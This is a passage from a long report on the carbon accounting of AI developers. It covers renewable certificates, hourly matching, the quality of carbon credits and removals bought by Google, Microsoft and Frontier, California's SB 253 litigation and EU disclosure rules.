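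Long-term contracts have a stronger claim to adding clean power, because a lender may refuse to finance a wind farm without a guaranteed price. But *System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies* (Xu et al., 2024) found that these contracts may add little in the long run. The study compared rules for corporate buyers using a model that chooses the cheapest set of power plants to meet demand. When companies matched their electricity use with carbon-free power over a whole year, emissions barely changed, because the plants they paid for mostly displaced similar plants that other investors would have built. Hourly matching reduced emissions, but at a higher cost.

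The disagreement is about whether that displacement happens. The model assumes that investors build every profitable project, so a corporate contract for solar power displaces someone else's solar farm. In reality, developers can struggle to find credit or a buyer, and a contract with Meta may get a project started. But if the main constraint is the queue for a grid connection, as it now is in much of the United States, a contract may only determine which company buys the next project's power. Contracts for new plants probably reduce emissions somewhat, and clearly more than unbundled certificates do, but it would be hard to show that they cancel a training run's emissions tonne for tonne.

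### Rewriting the Scope 2 rules

The GHG Protocol's 2015 guidance allows Meta to report zero training emissions. A draft revision, open for comment from October 2025 to January 2026, would make that harder by requiring hourly matching and deliverable power.

Hourly matching could greatly increase a training run's reported emissions. Suppose Meta had matched Llama 3.1's electricity entirely with solar power, and that the sun shone for eight hours a day. The GPUs ran day and night at a steady load, so to match the run's electricity over the year, the panels would have had to produce three times what it used during those eight hours. Under hourly matching, only the electricity used in those hours would count as clean. The other two thirds would add about 7,600 tonnes at the average emissions rate of the American grid. To lower that figure, Meta would have to buy wind power, batteries or nuclear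 power for the remaining hours.

Supporters of hourly matching want that incentive because a grid with plenty of solar panels gains little from another one at noon and needs clean supply in the evening. Annual matching counts clean power equally at both times. Riepin and Brown (2024), in *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement*, modelled European grids and found that buyers could match 90 to 95 per cent of their hours at a modest extra cost, but that the last few per cent became expensive unless new technologies were available.

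The Emissions First Partnership, a business group whose founders include Amazon and Meta, proposes instead to count avoided emissions. It argues that a clean plant should be judged by how much fossil generation it displaces, not by whether it runs in the buyer's region or in the same hour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre uses 1,000 MWh on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, for a total of 400 tonnes. Buying 1,000 MWh of wind power would avoid 800 tonnes in a coal-heavy region, where each MWh displaces 0.8 tonnes, but only 100 tonnes on a clean grid nearby, where each MWh displaces 0.1. The two purchases count equally under today's certificates, and a rule that power must be deliverable would favour the nearby one.

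This is a good objection to matching for its own sake, and the approach would direct money to the places with the dirtiest power. But the 800 tonnes are real only if nobody else would have built the wind farm, which is in doubt. Xu and colleagues also tested this strategy and found it had little more effect than annual matching, for the same reason. Amazon and Meta also stand to gain from it, since a company with large solar and wind contracts in coal regions would report a flattering total.

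Companies could report two separate figures, one for the emissions from the electricity they used and one for the estimated emissions their purchases avoided elsewhere. Alongside its Scope 2 draft, the GHG Protocol opened a second consultation on this kind of "consequential" accounting for the electricity sector. With separate figures, Meta could claim credit for a wind farm in a coal region without subtracting that credit from Llama's emissions.

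According to STX Group's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 revision* (2026), the consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, divided between two views of how corporate buying helps to clean up the grid. Trellis reports that just 22 per cent of respondents strongly favoured the hourly matching proposal. This figure measures how welcome the rule would be, not how well it would work. Many respondents buy or sell certificates, as STX Group does, and a stricter rule would raise the buyers' reported emissions without any change in their electricity use.

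To soften the change, the GHG Protocol's draft also includes exemptions for smaller organisations, standard load profiles for companies without hourly data, a phase-in over several years and a "legacy clause" for existing contracts. *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback* (Nellissery and Todea, 2026) describes support for the legacy clause as nearly universal. Depending on its final wording, the clause could let Meta continue for years to report zero emissions from electricity covered by its existing contracts.

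Companies may have to report hourly figures sooner under rules from the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets. The initiative will require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026). It has approved Meta's target for Scopes 1 and 2. Disclosure alone would not change the reported zero, but it would show how many hours of fossil power were behind that figure.

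### Microsoft pauses, Meta reconsiders

Microsoft has paused its use of "non-additional, unbundled renewable energy certificates" without waiting for new rules. In its 2026 sustainability report, it gave this pause and the expansion of its data centres as the two main reasons for a 25 per cent rise in its emissions, but did not say how much each contributed. ESG Today's *Microsoft’s Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals* quotes the passage, in which the company says it is giving priority to investments that bring new power to the grid.

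By using the word "non-additional", Microsoft concedes much of what Bjørn and colleagues had argued. The pause also shows how much such purchases can hide. Part of the reported increase in emissions came from buying fewer certificates, which did not make the power stations supplying the company burn more fuel. A customer who repeated the same training run in the same Microsoft data centre a year later could see its market-based emissions rise.

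At the same time, Microsoft announced in Nakagawa and Walsh's *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative* that it had met its goal of matching 100 per cent of its annual electricity use with renewable energy by 2025. S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) finds that the pause increased Microsoft's Scope 2 emissions. Full matching is hard to reconcile with rising market-based emissions. The two figures may cover different twelve-month periods, or the matching claim may let surplus clean power in one country make up for a shortfall in another, which the Scope 2 rules do not allow.

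Microsoft also has a harder goal, to match its electricity hour by hour by 2030, but Bloomberg's *Microsoft in Talks to Ax Energy Pledge Amid Data Center Boom* (2026) reported in May that the company was considering delaying or abandoning it. Google has a similar goal for the same year (Plautz, 2026, *The data center clean energy debate gets granular*). If Microsoft gives up, it will no longer be one of the few large companies that voluntarily chose hourly matching, the rule that the GHG Protocol is considering.

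Meta went further in November 2026, when two executives wrote in its sustainability report that the company was re-evaluating its timelines, including the 2030 date for its main climate goal, net zero across its value chain. eNCA's *Meta says 'reevaluating' 2030 net zero target amid AI buildout* (2026) quotes them as saying that they had expected steady growth and falling clean-energy costs when they set the goal, but "the reality has been far more complex". They also blamed delays in connecting clean power to the grid and the slow supply of low-carbon building materials. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that Meta is the first of the four largest operators to say it will reconsider its dates.

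Meta's net emissions rose by 45 per cent in 2025 to 11.9 million tonnes, while its location-based total was 21.7 million. Most of the 9.8 million tonne difference comes from clean-energy purchases, the same method Meta used to report Llama 3.1's 11,390 tonnes of training emissions as zero. The location-based total is about 1,900 times the Llama 3.1 figure, so the model cards cover a very small part of Meta's emissions.

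On paper, the 2030 goal is out of reach because of emissions that renewable energy certificates can't cover. Clancy reports that Meta's electricity use rose by 35 per cent in 2025 and the emissions from generating it by almost 38 per cent, but Meta has matched all its electricity with renewable purchases since 2020, so this did not raise its net total. The net total grew because emissions from purchased goods and services rose by 36 per cent, and those from capital goods, which include servers and buildings, by 58 per cent. Meta had pledged to keep Scope 3 emissions from exceeding their 2021 level, but they are now more than double that.

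The executives gave no date for a decision. In December 2026 Meta's sustainability page still listed a goal of net zero in 2030 and a promise to keep matching its annual electricity use with clean and renewable energy. As long as Meta keeps matching its electricity use and the 2015 rules stay in force, it can report market-based emissions of zero for any model it trains in its own data centres, even if it abandons the 2030 goal.

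## Google, Microsoft and Frontier: buying carbon credits

Companies buy carbon credits for emissions that renewable certificates can't cover. According to ESG Dive, Google called its operations carbon neutral from 2007 to 2022 because it bought credits for the emissions that its efficiency work and renewable purchases had not avoided. Google's *2024 Environmental Report* (2024) ended the claim starting in 2023.

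Google's claim to be carbon neutral covered its operations but left out most of its supply chain. In 2023, Scope 3 made up 75 per cent of the company's 14.3 million tonnes of emissions. The emissions that the claim did cover were growing fast. Google claimed neutrality every year from 2019 to 2022, while its market-based Scope 2 emissions tripled from 0.8 million to 2.5 million tonnes.

Rising emissions didn't force Google to stop claiming carbon neutrality, although Fortune's *AI has destroyed Google's promise of carbon neutrality* (2024) blames AI. At about $6 a credit, covering its 3.5 million tonnes of Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions in 2023 would have cost about $21 million, and Google had already pledged $200 million to carbon removal. It said it would rather spend on removals that could grow large enough to matter. Google now counts no credits in its emissions inventory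 and plans to resume counting them in 2030. Dropping the claim made its accounts more honest, because they now show the full 81 per cent rise in its emissions since 2019.

### How a standing forest becomes credits

Most of the credits that companies have bought are avoidance credits. In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to protect 100,000 hectares of tropical forest. It studies clearing in the surrounding region and predicts that without the project the forest would lose 2,000 hectares a year. The developer hires guards and pays local farmers, and satellites show a loss of only 500 hectares a year. The project gets credit for saving the other 1,500, which at 400 tonnes of CO2 per hectare comes to 600,000 tonnes a year.

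The registry, an organisation that sets the rules and issues the credits, deducts 10 per cent in case the project has pushed some clearing elsewhere. It puts 15 per cent of the remainder into a shared reserve against fires and other losses. An auditor, usually one the developer pays, checks the calculation. The developer can then sell 459,000 credits. A buyer who wants to claim a credit "retires" it so that nobody can use it again.

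The 500 hectares are the only loss anyone observed. If the forest would have lost 600 hectares without the project, the project saved 100 hectares and avoided 40,000 tonnes of emissions, and more than nine in ten of its credits represent no avoided emissions. Developers have a reason to predict heavy clearing, and the older rules gave them a lot of freedom in choosing the comparison region. An owner who never meant to clear the land can even sell credits for leaving it alone, in which case the project has no additionality.

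The deductions can also be too small. Ranchers may move to the next valley and clear as much forest there as they would have cleared in the project, which is called leakage. A fire may also burn the project's forest fifteen years later and release the carbon, which is called a reversal, while the buyer's own CO2 stays in the air for centuries. The reserve covers that loss only if fires are no worse than the registry expected.

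### What happened when researchers checked

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, tested 26 forest conservation projects in six countries. They compared deforestation in each project area after the project began with deforestation in a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unprotected forest areas that had previously lost trees at the same rate. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For 18 projects with enough information on credits, the researchers estimated that only 5.4 million of an expected 89 million credits, or 6 per cent, represented real reductions.

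A wider study found the problem across project types. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), Probst, Toetzke and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects with 51 studies of similar work done without credits. The projects had earned credits for almost a billion tonnes, a fifth of all the credits ever issued. Less than 16 per cent of that was real:

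| Project type | Share of credits that were real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a refrigerant by-product | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | None detectable |
| Changed management of logged forests | None detectable |

Wind farms did badly because most would have been built anyway, which is also the problem with certificates. The result for HFC-23 suggests that avoidance credits can work better where a factory can meter the gas it destroys than where someone has to guess what would have happened to a forest. But metering doesn't settle the baseline. Some Russian plants produced more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it.

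Verra, the largest registry, objected to the forest findings, arguing that control areas chosen by algorithm miss local causes of deforestation, such as a new road. Mitchard and colleagues (2023) argued in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* that West's group had used unsuitable satellite data, matched the areas badly and made calculation errors. Mitchard co-founded a company that maps forests for carbon projects, but that doesn't make the objections wrong. They are a reason to distrust the exact figure of 6 per cent, but a weaker defence of the credits themselves, because the pooled estimate for forests is 25 per cent, which still leaves three quarters of the credits with no real emissions reduction behind them.

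Verra no longer lets developers set their own baselines. It now estimates the deforestation expected across a whole region and divides it among projects by risk. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an independent body that labels higher-quality credits and has received a $1 million grant from Google's charitable arm, approved the new method in 2024. It had already refused its label to the existing renewable-energy methods, which covered about a third of the unretired credits on the market. Both changes address the right problem, but the label certifies methods rather than individual projects, and it will be years before anyone can repeat West's test on forests credited under the new rules.

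Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) doubt that such repairs will be enough. In *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, they review 25 years of evidence and conclude that widely used programmes overstate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more, and that the causes are built into offsetting itself. They recommend phasing out most kinds of offset and putting the money into durable carbon removal.

### What Google buys now

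Google has moved partly in that direction. In 2023 it signed its first removal contracts, for 62,500 tonnes from three American companies. By its 2026 report it had contracted 1.38 million tonnes of removal, plus over a million tonnes' worth of cuts in "superpollutants", gases such as methane that warm the climate strongly for a short time. Part of the removal comes from trees. Reuters' *Google deal makes Amazon reforestation its top source of carbon removal credits* (2025) describes a purchase of 200,000 tonnes from the Brazilian start-up Mombak. New trees take CO2 out of the air, so these credits don't depend on a guess about how much forest would otherwise have been cleared, but the trees can still burn.

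In September 2026 Google announced its largest carbon removal purchase, from the start-up Terradot, which spreads crushed volcanic rock on farmland. CO2 dissolved in rainwater reacts with the rock to form bicarbonate, which eventually washes into the sea and stays there for thousands of years. According to Pollution Online's *Terradot And Google Combine Superpollutants And Carbon Removal*, Google will buy a million tonnes of this removal by 2040. It will also buy a million tonnes' worth of methane cuts by 2030 from rice farmers in southern Brazil who agree to drain their flooded fields periodically. Draining lets oxygen into the soil, which hinders the microbes that make methane.

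The two halves are meant to work in sequence. Methane mostly clears from the atmosphere within about a decade, so cutting it reduces warming quickly but temporarily, and the rock takes over as that effect fades. Google should therefore count one million tonnes of lasting effect, not two. The timing also suits Google, because the methane credits arrive by 2030, when it plans to start counting credits again.

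Terradot's plan to wait longer before crediting the removal is an improvement, because the rock dissolves over years and the early change in the soil is small and hard to measure. But the scale is ambitious. Frontier, a group of removal buyers, estimates that a tonne of removal takes about four tonnes of rock. A million tonnes of removal would need four million tonnes of rock, eight times the roughly 500,000 that Terradot has spread so far. Google also has a financial interest in Terradot. Spock (2024), in *Our new deal to remove CO2 from the atmosphere by crushing rocks*, announced an investment in the company along with an earlier order for 200,000 tonnes of removal.

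The methane half is an avoidance credit, so it needs a baseline estimate of how many farmers would have drained their fields anyway to save water. In 2024 Verra rejected 37 Chinese rice projects of this kind after a quality review. The size of the credit also depends on the period over which methane's warming is averaged. ESG Today's *Google Signs its Largest-Ever Superpollutant Carbon Credit Deal* describes a similar purchase from Indian rice farms, which comes to 1 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent over 100 years or 3 million over 20. Google bought the credits using the more cautious 100-year figure.

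### Microsoft and a market with one big customer

Microsoft promised in 2020 to be carbon negative by 2030, removing more CO2 than it emits, and became by far the largest buyer of removals. Its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) lists contracts for 45 million tonnes from 29 projects in the year to June 2025. Most of its portfolio is newly planted forest, which it classes as low-durability, and bioenergy facilities that capture their CO2. Plants take carbon from the air as they grow, so burning them and storing the CO2 underground leaves less in the atmosphere than before.

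Microsoft signed contracts that year for more than 45 million tonnes of carbon removal, to be delivered over three decades. The trade publication Facilities Dive reported this as removal that Microsoft had contributed to during the year. Spread evenly, the contracts come to 1.5 million tonnes a year, about 7 per cent of the 21.1 million tonnes of emissions in Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), whose tables do not subtract removal credits.

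In April 2026 Microsoft staff began telling developers that carbon removal purchases were on hold, in one case for financial reasons, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026). Microsoft's sustainability chief, Melanie Nakagawa, replied that the programme "has not ended" and described a change of pace. Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026) reports that at least three developers still lost contracts they were negotiating.

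Microsoft did keep buying credits. In June it ordered nearly 37,000 tonnes from Alt Carbon, an Indian company that also spreads rock (Servan, 2026, *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat*). But by August its purchases were 80 per cent lower than in the same period a year earlier, and it had spent $41 billion on AI infrastructure between April and June (Loupia, 2026, *Microsoft investit davantage dans une IA polluante*). Microsoft had therefore not paused its purchases, but it had cut them by more than "change of pace" suggests.

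One explanation for the planned pause, raised in Changemakr Asia's *The math behind Microsoft's plan to pause carbon removal purchases*, is that Microsoft already holds enough credits. This is doubtful unless deliveries are heavily concentrated around 2030. Decarbonfuse puts Microsoft's contracts over three years at about 72.5 million tonnes, which would average 2.4 million tonnes a year if they all run for about three decades. Even if Microsoft halved its emissions from their 2020 level, it would still emit about 6.4 million tonnes in 2030.

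The slowdown mattered to the rest of the market because carbon removal developers who lose Microsoft have few other buyers. Microsoft made roughly 90 per cent of the world's removal purchases in 2025, according to figures from the data firm CDR.fyi cited in ESG Today's *Microsoft Pauses Carbon Removal Purchases*.

### Frontier's bet on future prices

Google, Shopify, the payments company Stripe and others set up Frontier in 2022 to promise $1 billion for carbon removal that hardly anyone could yet supply. They took the idea, called an advance market commitment, from global health, where donors had guaranteed purchases of a pneumococcal vaccine before companies had built the capacity to make it for poor countries. A start-up with a signed purchase contract can borrow to build a plant, and the buyers pay for most of the tonnes only on delivery.

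In June 2026 Frontier announced *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), bringing the total to $1.8 billion. The buyers included Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce, H&M Group and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Frontier doesn't break the sum down by company. It plans 10 to 15 large contracts, some running to 2040, and prefers places where governments seem likely to take over as buyers afterwards.

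So far its buyers have contracted about 1.8 million tonnes for $694 million, or roughly $385 a tonne. Frontier expects much lower prices once each method is operating at large scale:

| Method | How it works | Expected price per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass storage | Burying plant waste, or capturing the CO2 from burning it | $60–200 |
| Ocean alkalinity | Adding alkaline material so that seawater absorbs more CO2 | $70–200 |
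| Rock on farmland | Spreading crushed rock, as Terradot does | $75–200 |
| Surface mineralisation | Leaving crushed rock or mine waste to react with the air | $80–120 |
| Direct air capture | Filtering CO2 out of the air with machines | $200–300 |

Frontier made these forecasts and exists to make them come true. It says the error bars for the ocean and mineralisation methods are large.

Direct air capture also uses about 2 MWh of electricity per tonne of CO2 removed. Generating that much on the Texas grid, which powered most of the OLMo work, emits about 660 kg of CO2, which would cancel two thirds of the removal. Direct air capture makes sense only with clean power that nobody else would have used, which is the same additionality problem that Meta's certificates had.

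### The price of cancelling OLMo

The development, final training and hardware of the first OLMo models emitted an estimated 493 tonnes. Ecosystem Marketplace, which surveys sellers of carbon credits, found an average price of about $6 a tonne in 2024, and most of those credits were for avoided emissions. At that price, the Allen Institute could have claimed to offset the whole footprint for about $3,000.

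| Way of covering 493 tonnes | Credits bought | Price per credit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average voluntary credits | 493 | $6 | $3,000 |
| The same, if only 16% are real | 3,081 | $6 | $18,500 |
| Removal at Frontier's average price | 493 | $385 | $190,000 |

The middle row shows that bad credits might still be a cheap way to help the climate. Buying six credits for every tonne costs under $40 a tonne, a tenth of Frontier's price. But 16 per cent is an average over very different projects, and a buyer who happened to choose wind farms could buy 3,081 credits and avoid no emissions. Even a credit that does avoid emissions elsewhere doesn't remove OLMo's own emissions from the atmosphere.

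The removal price isn't prohibitive for one model. Renting 1.65 million GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each would cost $3.3 million, and durable removal would add about 6 per cent to that. Removing Olmo 3's 4,251 tonnes would cost about $1.6 million.

Carbon removal is in short supply. Companies in Frontier's portfolio delivered about 23,000 tonnes in 2025, twice as much as the year before, and expect to deliver more than 50,000 in 2026. Offsetting OLMo's emissions alone would have taken 2 per cent of the 2025 deliveries. Alphabet, Google's parent company, emitted about 18.8 million tonnes that year by the market-based figures in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*, so the 2025 deliveries would have covered about eleven hours of its emissions.

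RTTNews' *Microsoft halts carbon removal purchases hitting emerging industry hard* puts worldwide carbon removal at about 1.3 million tonnes a year. That is the usual estimate for newer methods and excludes ordinary forest planting, which absorbs around 2 billion tonnes a year. Even if Google and Microsoft had bought all 1.3 million tonnes, they would have covered about 3 per cent of their combined yearly emissions.

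### Does buying removal excuse growth?

Frontier argues that buying carbon removal at $385 a tonne now helps make it cheaper later, a case that doesn't depend on offsetting this year's emissions. Climate scientists expect the world to need to remove billions of tonnes a year to counter the emissions that are hardest to eliminate. The early plants are expensive and need funding, as solar panels once needed subsidies, and governments rarely buy untried technology. Frontier says that the number of removal companies has grown from about a dozen in 2022 to hundreds, and that its buyers signed the first commercial deals for several methods.

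Critics see the purchases as cover for rising emissions. Google's emissions rose by 18 per cent in 2025. Microsoft's rose by 25 per cent in its latest financial year, when it also contracted for 45 million tonnes of carbon removal. Cruz (2026) argues in *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises* that all four of the largest cloud companies have reworked their pledges to fit these increases. Google's headline total, for example, now leaves out about 4.4 million tonnes that the GHG Protocol's rules include.

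It seems very unlikely that either company would have built fewer data centres without removal credits. There is some evidence on this from other industries. In *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies* (2025), Stolz and Probst studied 89 large companies and found that those using offsets did not differ significantly in their climate efforts from those that didn't. Their spending on offsets was only about 1 per cent of what they invested. This counts against both the fear that credits hold back emission cuts and the hope that buying them makes a company more serious about cutting emissions.

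Microsoft could afford to buy far more carbon removal than it does. At Frontier's price, removing all of its 21.1 million tonnes would cost about $8 billion a year, or 5 per cent of its AI spending at last spring's rate. The carbon removal industry could not supply anything like that quantity, but Microsoft also chose to order less in 2026.

So the purchases look defensible as funding for an industry but weak as a subtraction from emissions, though neither company currently subtracts them. Google plans to halve its emissions from their 2019 level by 2030 and neutralise the rest with credits. By its own headline measure, that would leave about 4 million tonnes a year to neutralise. All its removal and methane contracts, including both halves of the Terradot deal, total roughly 5.4 million tonnes, which would cover less than five months of emissions at the 2025 level.

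### Damage that a carbon credit can't cover

Even a perfect removal credit would not reduce the damage from water use and mining. Rock dissolving in Brazil can make up for the CO2 from a gas plant in Texas, but it doesn't refill a Texan aquifer or remove toxic metals from the soil around a copper smelter. A buyer could offset all the carbon from making an A100 without reducing the toxicity from its copper heat sink.

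Carbon removal can cause environmental damage of its own. By Frontier's figures, removing a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by spreading crushed rock on farmland would require quarrying and crushing about four billion tonnes of rock. Crops grown for bioenergy need land and water.

Some credits do save water. The Indian rice project is expected to save 1.5 trillion litres by 2030, about 36 times what Alphabet's operations consumed in 2025. As with other irrigation projects, the reduction in water consumption is probably much smaller, and all of it stays in India. Google reports water replenishment separately, at 78 per cent of its freshwater consumption in 2025, with the local limits described earlier.

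## California's emissions law and European reporting rules

Google, Mistral and Meta each chose which footprint figures to publish. California has tried to remove that choice for large companies' greenhouse gas emissions. SB 253, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act of 2023, requires every company that does business in the state and has more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report its emissions each year, including those outside California. The law applies to both private and listed companies. The judges who reviewed it in 2026 estimated that it covers about 1,971 companies, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), while Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026) gives about 2,500.

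California's law required companies to report their direct emissions (Scope 1) and those from the energy they buy (Scope 2) in 2026. In 2027 they were to add Scope 3, which covers their supply chains and products.

### The first reports

The state's air regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), moved the first deadline from 10 August to 10 November 2026. CARB also allowed a parent company to file one report for its subsidiaries, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). SpaceX, whose AI division runs the Colossus data centres near Memphis, could therefore file a single total for its rockets and its computers.

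In the first year, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) let companies send an existing annual report, reuse figures they had given to another programme, or fill in a template, according to its guidance, *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026). The law requires an outside check of the figures from 2026, but CARB accepted reports without one. It also let companies choose their own emission factors, partly because the US Environmental Protection Agency had not released its 2024 grid data on time, so two companies on the same grid could report different emissions for the same electricity.

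CARB made its largest concession to companies that were neither collecting emissions data on 5 December 2024 nor planning to, asking them only for a letter saying so. A young AI company with billions in revenue could have met the November deadline with a one-page letter. These allowances end after 2026, and CARB is still drafting the rules for later years.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

*Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Farm Bureau Federation, sued to stop the law. They argued that it forces companies to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. On 9 November 2026, the day before the deadline, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed the Scope 1 and 2 reports to go ahead. It found the Scope 3 requirement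 likely unconstitutional, along with all of SB 261, a companion law that requires companies to report how climate change threatens their business.

The difference came from how the judges classified the speech. American courts review rules on commercial speech, such as product warnings, more leniently than rules on other speech. The majority treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the judges also accepted studies finding that this kind of mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent.

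The Ninth Circuit judges held that Scope 3 figures mostly describe what other companies do, so the state had to meet a much stricter test. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains why the state failed it. A company has to collect Scope 3 data from suppliers or estimate it from industry averages, and the judges thought neither method accurate enough to justify requiring disclosure. California could encourage voluntary reporting or make its own estimates instead, and it had offered no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

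The objection about accuracy has some merit for AI hardware. Published estimates of the emissions from making an H100 differ about sevenfold, depending on how much of the surrounding equipment they include. But Scope 2 figures, which the judges accepted as factual, can vary even more. Under rules that the GHG Protocol is still revising, Meta could report the emissions from the electricity used to train Llama 3.1 as either 11,390 tonnes or zero.

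The proposed alternatives also look weak for AI. Voluntary reporting has left most models with no published footprint. A state agency making its own estimates would be missing the same information as other outsiders, and one outside estimate for BLOOM was more than four times its developers' figure.

The ruling settles only what California may enforce while the lawsuit continues, so Marketplace goes too far in saying the court decided that the 2027 reports are illegal. The district court still has to hear the full case, and must first decide whether Scope 3 is severable, meaning that the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. If it isn't, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could fall too. The business groups and the state had until about 23 November to ask a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, and neither appears to have announced a request. Either side could also go to the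 Supreme Court.

### What the surviving half covers

Embodied carbon in chips and servers counts as Scope 3 for their buyers, so the ruling removes it from the reports that SB 253 requires. Nvidia's upstream supply chain emits about 35 times as much as generating the electricity Nvidia uses. The company still publishes its supply chain emissions, but the surviving part of the law doesn't require it to.

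Emissions from rented computing are harder to classify. Under the GHG Protocol, a company chooses how to define the boundary of its operations. If it uses operational control, it counts emissions from the equipment it runs, including leased equipment. If it uses financial control, equipment on an ordinary rental agreement counts as the owner's, and the tenant reports the emissions from it under Scope 3. If the laboratory in the invented run leased its 1,000 GPUs and ran them itself, it would report 480 tonnes of Scope 2 emissions under operational control and none under financial control. If it instead bought computing time from a cloud company that runs the machines, the 480 tonnes would normally fall into Scope 3 under either method.

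Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*, pointed out in August that OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from companies including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, so they might classify most of their emissions as Scope 3. At the time, that classification would have delayed the figures until 2027. After the ruling, it could keep them out of the compulsory reports permanently.

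Emissions from rented data centers would still appear in California's data if the landlord is large enough to report. For example, emissions from the gas turbines at Colossus, where Anthropic pays for computing, would count under SpaceX's Scope 1 if SpaceX operates the turbines. But a landlord's total isn't broken down by tenant, so readers could add up the sector's emissions more easily than a single developer's.

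Developers that control their own power supply will have less room to do this. *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels* (Yoder, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $3.4 billion deal in September 2026 with OnePWR Solutions, a Texas company, to power data centres with gas-fired engines. If Anthropic operates the engines, their emissions belong in its Scope 1, which the court left in place and which renewable energy certificates cannot reduce. If OnePWR operates them and sells the electricity to a data centre that Anthropic rents, the emissions could fall under Anthropic's Scope 3.

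### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

Raimonde and Maxwell found that by August 2026 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published its emissions, a sustainability report or a net-zero target, although Anthropic had joined Frontier, a group of carbon removal buyers. Both companies were preparing for the California deadline. Anthropic was measuring its company-wide footprint with Watershed, a carbon accounting firm, and had advertised for a director of infrastructure and energy accounting. OpenAI said it was coordinating with its data centre partners, which suggests that it was at least collecting figures for rented machines.

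It isn't publicly clear what either company did on 10 November. Six days later, Marketplace knew of no earlier carbon report from either company and described no new one. They may have filed figures that aren't public yet, or sent the letter for companies without data. Neither appears to have said how it classifies rented computing, so even a published total would be hard to interpret.

Investors have put little pressure on AI companies. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, despite criticism from Greenpeace over its climate impact. When SpaceX prepared its listing, it named water scarcity as a business risk but did not address emissions. Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at Yale, asked Raimonde and Maxwell what incentive a company has to discuss such a risk if neither regulators nor shareholders require it. Some shareholders still want better climate disclosure,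 which has recently won about a quarter of the votes at large technology companies, according to the investment firm Trillium.

A company-wide figure from OpenAI or Anthropic would be more informative than one from Google because nearly all of their computing is AI. Eric Masanet, whose review of water estimates appears earlier, told Marketplace that technology companies' reports don't list AI separately, so readers can't distinguish it from video streaming or email. A total from OpenAI or Anthropic would still combine research with serving users, and separating the two would again depend on spending data like Denain and Wu's.

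### Europe's data centre database

European Union rules go further than California's on water. The revised Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use, water use, waste heat and renewable power to a European database each year. Anyone with a site's annual electricity and water use could calculate its on-site WUE and estimate the water consumed by the power plants that supply it.

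The public can't see water figures for individual sites, because the European Commission publishes its database only as totals and averages for countries and for the whole EU. A national average for Spain, for example, combines sites in the dry south with others on the rainy northern coast. *AI is thirsty* (Kapanadze, 2026) reports that investigative journalists found that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had persuaded the Commission to keep data centres' water figures secret. Officials can see the site figures, so the secrecy mainly affects residents, researchers and customers.

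Operators usually defend confidentiality on commercial grounds. Rivals can infer from a site's electricity figures how much computing it holds and how heavily the company uses it, and the directive itself protects trade secrets. This is a reasonable argument for withholding detailed or frequent power data. It is a much weaker argument for withholding a site's annual water use, which reveals little about the computers inside, particularly now that Microsoft has begun to publish water and power figures for individual sites.

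### The AI Act and company reports

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that applies to individual models. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to keep technical documentation that includes the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer that hasn't measured the energy may estimate it from the computing used. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, and national authorities can ask to see this documentation, but the developer doesn't have to publish it or give the energy figure to companies that build products on the model.

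The EU AI Act's documentation rules do not require figures for water or hardware manufacture, and they leave unclear whether a model's energy consumption includes experiments and failed runs. Including them would increase the GPU-hours counted for Olmo 3 more than fivefold. The Act exempts most openly released models from these rules, unless they are powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk". The exemption probably covers models like OLMo, whose developers have published far more than the Act would have required.

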